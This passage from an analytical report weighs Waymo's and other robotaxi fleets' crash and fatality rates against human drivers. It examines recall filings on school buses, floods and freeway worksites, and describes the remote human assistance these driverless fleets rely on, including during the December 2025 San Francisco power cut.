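In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, at 3.60 against 3.48 per million miles. This difference means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there by the end of 2024, with two reportable crashes, according to the appendix to the institute's paper. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate.

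Two crashes are compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. If Waymo's cars were 68 percent safer in Austin, as they were overall, they would have had two or more crashes in that distance about one time in eight. So the result doesn't suggest that Austin was unusually hard for them, and it couldn't have shown that Austin was easy.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin. Its injury crash rate there was 0.52 per million miles, 84 percent below the benchmark of 3.25.

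### Fleets without a usable crash rate

The institute found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, 41 of them with no driver in the car, and 10 involving Zoox, none recorded as driverless. It couldn't calculate crash rates for either company because it lacked adequate mileage figures.

Tesla's claim of 380,000 unsupervised miles without a notable incident is weak evidence of safety, even if it is accurate. At the institute's crash rate for human drivers, people would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, and they would have none about one time in five. At its mid-October pace, Tesla would cover about seven million unsupervised miles in three months. Human drivers would have nearly 30 police-reported crashes over that distance, which is enough for a useful comparison if Tesla releases full descriptions of its crashes.

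There seems to be no study comparing the crashes of Chinese fleets with those of local human drivers. Baidu reports how many kilometres its cars cover, but mileage alone doesn't measure safety, and the American crash-reporting order doesn't apply in China.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the share of each crash type in American driverless fleets with its share in a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers from 2021 to 2024. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so it could include companies that don't publish theirs. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written crash descriptions into the federal crash types. Because companies report many trivial incidents, Jang counted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash.

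Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in Levy and Murnane's left turn, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

The result for turning crashes is less certain, because the federal data gives no direct way to check how accurately the model recognised them. A smaller share of turning crashes also doesn't show a lower rate, since a fleet could have an ordinary number of them and many crashes of other kinds. But both findings are consistent with the crash rates that Waymo and the institute calculated.

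Jang also found that in fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the other vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal by definition. The ratio was similar without Waymo, but it was based on so few crashes that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly half. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was standing still in 65 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for human-driven cars.

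### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion human-driven miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over the same distance. This number is lower because the first rate counts a fatal crash between two cars twice.

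Waymo's cars were in two known fatal crashes over that period. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died, and Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that the Waymo was not being blamed. In September 2025, according to Waymo, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rode into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another vehicle then hit the rider and drove off.

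A third fatal crash involving a Waymo happened in August 2026, after the published data ends. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a page by the law firm Reyes Law, also counts three fatal crashes through August and finds that the records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

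The fleet has had two fatal crashes, compared with six expected at the human rate, a difference that could be due to chance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, and the confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to show a difference in fatal crashes. If the count were three, the fleet would need about 400 million comparable miles before the interval excluded the human rate.

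Counting only deaths that the car caused would favour Waymo more. If the human driver would have been to blame in half of those six fatal crashes, Waymo would have caused none against an expected three, which would happen by chance about one time in 20. But the half is an assumption, and police don't record blame consistently enough for a reliable estimate.

Serious injuries drop sharply, but there are too few cases to tell whether deaths fall as steeply. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so its three serious crashes presumably include both fatal ones.

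### Testing the objections

Waymo wrote or helped to write much of this research, and the institute's study still relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions. But Waymo's crash rate would match the institute's rate for human drivers only if the company had driven less than a third of the distance it claims. Waymo also files mileage with California's regulator.

The crash descriptions are a more serious weakness. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but Jang's language model identified only seven of these from the company's text. Teoh and colleagues also used the text to judge who hit whom, though people may be better at this than the model. Jang's rear-end figure avoids the problem because it uses the recorded points of contact.

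It is also subjective to judge from a description whether a crash was worth reporting. Police had some involvement in 16 percent of the crashes that the institute judged not reportable. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless crashes, about 49 more might belong in the count. Adding all of them would raise the rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 percent below the human figure.

People under-report crashes, which mostly makes human drivers look safer than they are, so the dispute is over how much to correct for it. Without the correction, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to that benchmark shrinks from 82 to 74 percent.

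The choice of benchmark matters more, especially in San Francisco. Waymo expects human drivers there to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute found 1.27. Adjusting for unreported injuries would raise the institute's figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's choice is better in principle because it compares driving in the same places. Still, Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below its benchmark but 47 percent below the institute's 1.27.

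The same calculation for all the cities combined gives a 55 percent reduction. This comparison is biased against Waymo because it includes very minor injuries in Waymo's crashes but only police-reported injuries in human drivers' crashes.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared self-driving cars with Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and found that test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers. The rates in its main comparison range from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, far above the institute's 4.06, so the two sets of results can't be combined. The paper also covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles.

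Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that "safer than humans" is an unacceptably low standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. But their injury crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's reported figure. The very best drivers may achieve that, and it is a much higher standard than people meet now.

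Waymo's cars are also newer than most, which could affect the comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined this using liability claims, which people make when they hold the other side responsible for damage or injury, instead of police reports. Waymo reports that over 25 million miles, its cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, they had 86 and 90 percent fewer. The age of the car therefore explains little of the difference, although Waymo took part in this research too.

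About half of Waymo's driverless cars in the institute's reportable crashes were empty, so no one inside could be hurt. Among the crashes that Jang compared for severity, people were injured in 28 percent of those with driverless cars and 66 percent of those with human drivers. When the driverless car carried passengers, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, which is also 82 percent, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard.

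The results can't be extended to a freeway at 70 miles an hour or a winter in Minneapolis. The comparisons cover only surface streets, while 22 percent of human crashes in the institute's areas happened on interstates and freeways. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and it has had to pause driverless freeway rides. The cities in the data also have almost no snow. The comparisons are still fair, because the institute excluded freeways from the human data too, and human drivers in those cities also face little snow.

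Rain and darkness are less of a gap in the crash record. Roads were wet in 3 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes and 5 percent of human ones, while 41 percent of Waymo's and 27 percent of human ones happened in the dark. Without mileage for each condition, these shares can't show how well the cars drive in the rain or at night. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then than people do, the benchmark is probably a little too strict.

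### A low average and a rare situation

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even in the comparison least favorable to Waymo, so a car doesn't need humanlike ability in every field to drive more safely than people within the limits its operator sets. This record reflects the whole service, including the choice of streets and the remote staff who advise the cars.

Waymo argues that its crash rate couldn't be so low if its cars failed at many of the challenging situations that people handle in a lifetime. This is a good argument about situations that come up regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light, but it doesn't work for much rarer ones. Suppose some kind of situation occurs once in ten million miles and Waymo's cars injure somebody every time. Over 271 million miles, this would cause about 27 injury crashes,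 which could easily be among the 183 that Waymo had.

Rare situations have together caused at most those 183 injury crashes, or one per 1.5 million miles, while human drivers have one about every 265,000 miles from all causes. Such cars may keep failing in new ways, as Marcus and Cummings predict, and still be no more dangerous than human drivers on these streets.

An injury count also leaves out mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) gives Waymo's figure of 88 percent fewer injury crashes in Atlanta. It also mentions reports of Waymo cars there passing stopped school buses, entering an active crime scene and driving into floodwater.

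## Failures that look unlike human error, and their causes

Waymo's cars avoid the errors people make when they drink, text or fall asleep, but they have driven past school buses while children were getting off, into floodwater, and between traffic cones onto closed freeway lanes. Although these mistakes have injured few people, they resemble the failures that Marcus, Mitchell and Cummings expected from a machine that doesn't understand what it encounters.

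The best evidence on what causes these failures comes from recall filings. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must write its own report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including a chronology and a remedy. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually new software or a new limit on where they drive. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" box empty in three of its filings, so readers have to infer the cause from what it wrote about the defect and the remedy.

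There are three main explanations to test. The car may have failed to detect something, such as a sign. It may have detected enough but ranked two rules wrongly, for instance by putting the flow of traffic ahead of a signal to stop. Or its software may not have captured the purpose of what it detected, for instance that a bus stops to let children off or that cones keep cars away from people at work. Engineers describe faults in terms of detection and priority, so a filing is unlikely to mention the third explanation even if it is the right one.

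### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. In Atlanta on September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. It passed close to students getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and continued past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

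NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of that one incident. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other incidents were very likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon documented 19. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether the company would stop driving at school drop-off and pick-up times, as the district had requested.

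Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized clearing the path over staying still. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

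The cars had usually slowed or stopped first, so they had evidently detected the bus. The filing supports a ranking error, which would be fixed by changing the ranking, but it is also compatible with software that did not understand why the bus had stopped. The features that caused the trouble were there before August, and they did no harm in these encounters until the new prediction method wrongly predicted that the car was blocking someone. Anyone who understood the stop would realise that a bus with its stop arm out and children on the steps isn't trying to leave. The older software may not have understood this either, and may simply have made better predictions.

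The violations continued. A lawyer for the Austin district wrote that five happened after Waymo's November 5 letter about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, but Austin officials knew of at least three cases after the rollout ended (The Washington Times, 2025). In November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the regulator is keeping the total confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

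The fix may still have worked quite well. The fleet used the faulty release widely for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at two million a week. At the same pace, it would have driven another 100 million miles in the 50 weeks between the end of the rollout and the opening of the query. Even if the fix had cut the rate of violations by four-fifths, slightly more of them would have happened after it than before. School holidays lower that estimate of later violations, and the growth of the fleet raises it. But if the August release had been the only cause, violations should have almost stopped after the fix.

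### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water.

In this case the sensors and software detected the floodwater, though it seems to be one of the hazards that a car relying on geometry is most likely to mistake for clear road. The filing doesn't give enough detail to rule out that they misjudged its depth. The mention of faster roads suggests that the software ranked the dangers wrongly, perhaps by giving too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. A driver who knows what deep water does to a car would stop despite that danger, but so would a program with a simple rule never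 to enter water of uncertain depth.

Waymo began restricting its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On May 11, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it had not yet supplied the final remedy. Restrictions like these can work even if nobody knows why the car drove into the water, so they provide no evidence about the cause.

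Koopman says in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that flooding is one of three problems that came back after a quick fix. The evidence that flooding recurred is weaker than the evidence for the buses, because he gives no dates for the floods and Waymo lists only the April 20 event in its filing.

### Freeway worksites

Worksite failures have the longest record. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and five did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day.

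In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. For the San Francisco cars, it blamed a misplaced priority on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" a failure to recognise the worksite, so the cars may have missed the worksite or recognised it but given it too little priority. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the San Francisco cars, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). His account is consistent with the car taking the only empty lane to avoid the merging traffic, but one passenger's impression can't establish how the software prioritised the dangers.

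The cars probably registered the cones as objects, since they drove between them. If so, they treated each cone as an obstacle and missed what the row meant. Fu and colleagues imagined the opposite error, in which a car might brake for meaningless cones on a truck carrying them. Driving between the cones is the best evidence in any of the filings that the cars didn't understand the purpose of what they detected. But an engineer can write a rule that a row of cones closes a lane, and a car can follow it without understanding that people are working behind the cones. A car might also break that rule because, at freeway speed, it failed to recognize widely spaced cones as a row.

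Waymo's June remedy addressed both of the causes it had suggested. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also did more to identify planned worksites in advance and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on June 25, but the full return seems to have taken longer, since Hubbard put the time off freeways at more than two months.

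It happened again in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but the three cars on November 9 still drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

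California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban covers driverless testing and paid rides (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will last until Waymo corrects the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The department referred to three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 on November 5 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Those may be among the first eight incidents, or the department and the recall filing may give different dates for the same event.

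Waymo then paused all driverless freeway rides and filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, on November 19. It had found no final fix by the end of the month. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so after 24 reported incidents, Waymo's stated cause still included both perception and the car's response.

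### Cruise in 2023

The most serious of these failures involved Cruise, which General Motors owned. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

In its recall filing that November, Cruise wrote that the software had wrongly classed the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs. The software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or track them.

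This was a failure of perception. The rule to pull over made sense for the crash the software had registered, so a wrong ranking isn't needed to explain the failure. But a person wouldn't have had to see the pedestrian's legs to infer that she was probably under the car, because she had been in front of it a moment earlier and was no longer visible. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Mitchell's point that babies know a hidden object still exists applies unusually well here, although engineers can also program a car to remember a pedestrian it can no longer see.

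Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a similar crash. It estimated that, without the change, such an event with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only a few million miles, so test driving would probably not have revealed the problem. The fix never had a proper trial because California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

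Much less is known about the Cruise car that Marcus mentions, which got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco in August 2023. No public filing seems to give a cause. Wet concrete looks a lot like finished road, so the cameras may not have picked up the difference. The car may also have failed to connect the grey surface with signs of roadworks around it. Nobody outside the company can tell without a record of what the software detected.

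### What recurrence can show

The school bus and worksite failures seem to come more from the car's lack of any understanding of what a stop arm or a row of cones is for than from one bad ranking. Correcting a bad ranking should fix the failure it caused. Without that understanding, though, a correction may work only in scenes like the ones engineers studied, and the failure will return in a slightly different form.

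But failures caused by ordinary software faults can also return after a fix, because the fix may be too narrow, a second fault may produce the same behavior, or a later release may undo the repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that failures return after a fix 90 percent of the time when the car lacks an idea of purpose and 40 percent of the time when it has an ordinary fault. Someone who initially thought the two causes equally likely should, after one recurrence, raise the chance of a missing idea of purpose from 50 to about 70 percent, which still leaves about a 30 percent chance of an ordinary fault.

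Koopman asks whether Waymo's fixes keep failing because the company has switched to end-to-end machine learning, though he has no direct evidence for this. If he is right, the immediate problem is that learned models are hard to correct, which could be true however much the model understood. He criticizes Waymo's management more firmly, for keeping the cars running after each quick fix and ordering recalls only after prominent news stories.

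In its 2025 letter on school buses, the regulator requested video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. Those records should show whether the software missed the stop arm or detected it and drove on anyway. They would be less useful for deciding whether the car lacked an idea of purpose. The best test for that would be to change a scene's appearance but not its purpose, for example by closing a lane with barrels or a parked truck instead of cones. A fix that worked in all these cases would be evidence against the idea that the car had only learned to recognise one arrangement of objects.

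The regulator also asked what part remote staff had played in the school bus incidents. If a staff member told a waiting car that it could go, the mistake was at least partly human.

### The comparison with human drivers

People often pass stopped school buses too. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the rate.

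The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services asks school bus drivers to count the vehicles that illegally pass their stopped buses on a single day. Its recent estimates are around 40 million illegal passes per school year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so this is roughly one pass for every 80,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's two million miles a week would illegally pass about 25 stopped buses every week. According to Bot Mutiny, the Austin and Atlanta school districts documented a total of 25 Waymo cases.

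This suggests that Waymo's cars may well have been better than people even while they had the fault. But the two districts cover only part of Waymo's territory, and a robotaxi on city streets probably meets more school buses per mile than an average driver, who drives many miles on freeways. A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus. The regulator asked Waymo how many stopped buses its cars had met, but no figure appears to be public.

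Waymo also responded to the school bus reports by citing its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That rate is relevant to how dangerous the cars are overall, but it doesn't show how they behave around school buses, which they encounter on a small fraction of their trips.

Human drivers also drive into floods. According to the National Weather Service, more than half of American flood drownings happen this way. People also enter closed lanes, through inattention or impatience, but there seems to be no reliable rate for this. A driver who enters a worksite and leaves without hitting anything usually leaves no record, whereas Waymo has to account for what its cars do. Waymo also hasn't published enough about its freeway mileage to calculate a rate from its 24 incidents.

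### Whether strangeness matters

A failure that people wouldn't make can matter in ways that its past frequency doesn't capture. But injury counts rightly treat two errors alike if they are equally likely to kill someone, even if one looks stranger. A regulator that banned self-driving cars only because their errors looked odd could easily leave people with more dangerous human drivers.

Other road users have learned to deal with human mistakes. A human driver who ignores a school bus usually keeps going, and a child at the kerb can see the car coming. Some of the Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then set off again while the bus's stop arm was still out. This could be more dangerous than not stopping at all, because a child may take a stopped car as a sign that it is safe to cross. Waymo noted in its recall filing that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the bus.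 That does offer protection, but a child who steps out from in front of the bus may be hidden until it is too late to brake.

Failures of this kind also tend to affect several cars at once. Human drivers enter worksites for separate reasons, so a road crew might face one stray car on a bad night. Waymo's cars run the same software, and seven of them made the same mistake near San Francisco on one day. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also left many of its cars stalled at once. But one good update can correct every car, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do.

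A software update can also suddenly change how a whole fleet behaves. Human drivers as a group make much the same mistakes from year to year, so last year's rate of mistakes is a good estimate of this year's. A release meant to change how Waymo's cars predict other road users caused them to start driving away from school buses. Their record over millions of miles on earlier software did not show that this would happen.

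## How much human help driverless cars still use

The remote staff who advise Waymo's cars sometimes make mistakes. In one of the school bus cases, federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If remote workers supply the judgement whenever a car meets an unusual situation, driverless fleets may still depend on human general intelligence.

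### From request to answer

Markey questioned seven American companies in February 2026, and his office collected their replies in one file. The file begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from a developer of self-driving trucks, and includes a long letter from Waymo.

A Waymo car sends a request for human help when its software classifies a situation as ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently continue on its own. The request may be about a path around an obstacle, or only about whether the cabin is clean. Nobody is watching the car before it sends the request, which the system then passes to an available agent qualified to handle that type.

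The person who answers a Zoox car's request for help can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see its planned next move. Cars from Motional, another robotaxi developer, send a proposed plan to a human agent, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area.

The car keeps control of steering and braking. It checks each suggestion from a remote agent against what its sensors detect and can reject or delay it, as one Waymo car did when a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and about 250 for those abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds, which is far too slow to avoid a collision, so the car has to do that by itself. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests for help before an agent answers.

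Being able to refuse advice protects a car well against being sent down a path that would hit something. It protects less well against a wrong answer about what a scene means, since the car may have asked because its software couldn't tell. That may be why the car at the school bus accepted bad advice.

### Remote driving, rider support and roadside help

In remote driving, a person elsewhere moves the car directly. Tesla allows this as a last resort. Its staff can take over a car that is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its agents can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 none had done so outside training.

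Rider support staff talk to passengers, for example to explain how to get out when a trip can't continue, but they don't advise the car. Roadside helpers go to a car that remote advice can't free and move it by hand. Companies employ some of these helpers, but police officers and firefighters also do the job. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency management director complained at a hearing that San Francisco had become "a default roadside assistance". At the same hearing, city supervisors discussed whether Waymo could pay a company such as DoorDash to send people to stalled cars.

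### The numbers that exist

The best figures on how often driverless cars get help from people come from Cruise in late 2023, soon after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in a crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that people helped the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex urban areas. According to Gizmodo, the company told CNBC that a help session typically occurred every four to five miles. If the cars averaged 11 mph, these figures imply that each session lasted about half a minute to a minute.

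Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, so each assistant would have been busy for between 30 and 80 percent of a shift. In comments quoted by Teslarati, Vogt pointed out that the mileage figure counted every session a car started, including many that the car resolved before a person looked.

Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half were in the United States, including everyone who dealt with collisions and other emergencies. Waymo had more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 per agent on duty, so its cars appear to have needed much less help than Cruise's.

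But many of those cars are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If cars in service average 15 mph, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment. That is about 23 per agent, which is not far from Cruise's ratio.

The number of staff doesn't show how often the cars need answers, either. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents could give 8,400 an hour, or one for every three miles the fleet drives. The same number of people could therefore be on duty whether Waymo's cars need answers as often as Cruise's did or a hundred times less often.

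### What companies do not publish

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people step in. Waymo wrote that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests for help per mile, but it treats that rate and its ratio of staff to cars as trade secrets. It again declined to give the ratio at a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

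Motional gave the only figure on change over time. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 but only about 6 percent by early 2026, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. If other requests per mile had stayed level, total requests per mile would have fallen by nearly nine-tenths. Motional doesn't say whether the total fell, and the share could have shrunk simply because other kinds of request increased.

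California collects something close to an official measure of how often driverless cars need human help. In 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission decided to require reports of "stoppage events", in which a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Operators can ask the commission to keep the details confidential. Platform Aeronaut, a site that tracks the filings, lists 935 driverless stoppage entries and 50,433 driverless trips for Zoox in the second quarter of 2026. If each entry is one stop, that is about one stop for every 54 trips. The data don't include brief requests for help, such as one that an agent answers in ten seconds.

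### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Drivers are supposed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo designs its cars to do the same. Even in this ordinary situation, the cars sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that they should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had adopted these checks as a precaution in its early days and was still using them with a much larger fleet. In a later filing, Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that a car that had asked would wait for the answer.

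Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help began to rise far above the usual volume. A long queue builds when requests even modestly exceed what agents can answer. If agents could answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrived, 300 cars would be waiting after an hour, and the last of them would wait another 15 minutes.

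Smith observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the waiting robotaxis also blocked one another, so staff might need to free particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately could respond to the car at the back of a jam while the one at the front is still stuck.

Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

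Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Some long stops happened elsewhere because cars were stuck in traffic. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. So the cars could usually do the driving, but the exceptions caused harm.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked firefighters on their way to the substation, and a third blocked a fire engine or other emergency vehicle heading to an active fire. A city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

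Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. Waymo was therefore short of people to answer first responders' calls, as well as agents to advise its cars.

At a commission conference in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the figures three weeks later.

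Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help at dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

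This remedy suggests that the agents had mostly been confirming what the cars would have done anyway. In Fortune (2025), Koopman similarly blamed operational management rather than the cars' software. But the remedy also involves telling the cars something a human driver would work out after passing a few dark junctions. One message to the fleet can replace hundreds of separate answers, which lowers help per mile without making the cars any better at interpreting what they encounter.

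### Whether this counts as self-driving

Brooks argues that a service in which people intervene is not what "self-driving" originally promised, and that the rate of intervention will decide whether the business succeeds. He has a point about the economics, since a fleet that needed one assistant for every two cars would save little on drivers. A low rate can also mislead, because a company can reduce the help its cars need by keeping them off difficult streets. In San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, Brooks saw empty Waymo and Cruise cars every time he left home, but almost never on his own block, which is very difficult for human drivers.

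The opposing view is that occasional advice to a car that has already stopped is ordinary engineering. Aurora compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, and calling a dispatcher doesn't mean a trucker can't drive. Brad Ideas' *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that even Cruise's few requests an hour weren't a safety problem and didn't hurt its commercial prospects. Vogt thought the rate was already low enough that reducing it much further would save little money. On this view, a falling rate would show that the cars need people less, and the rate wouldn't have to reach zero.

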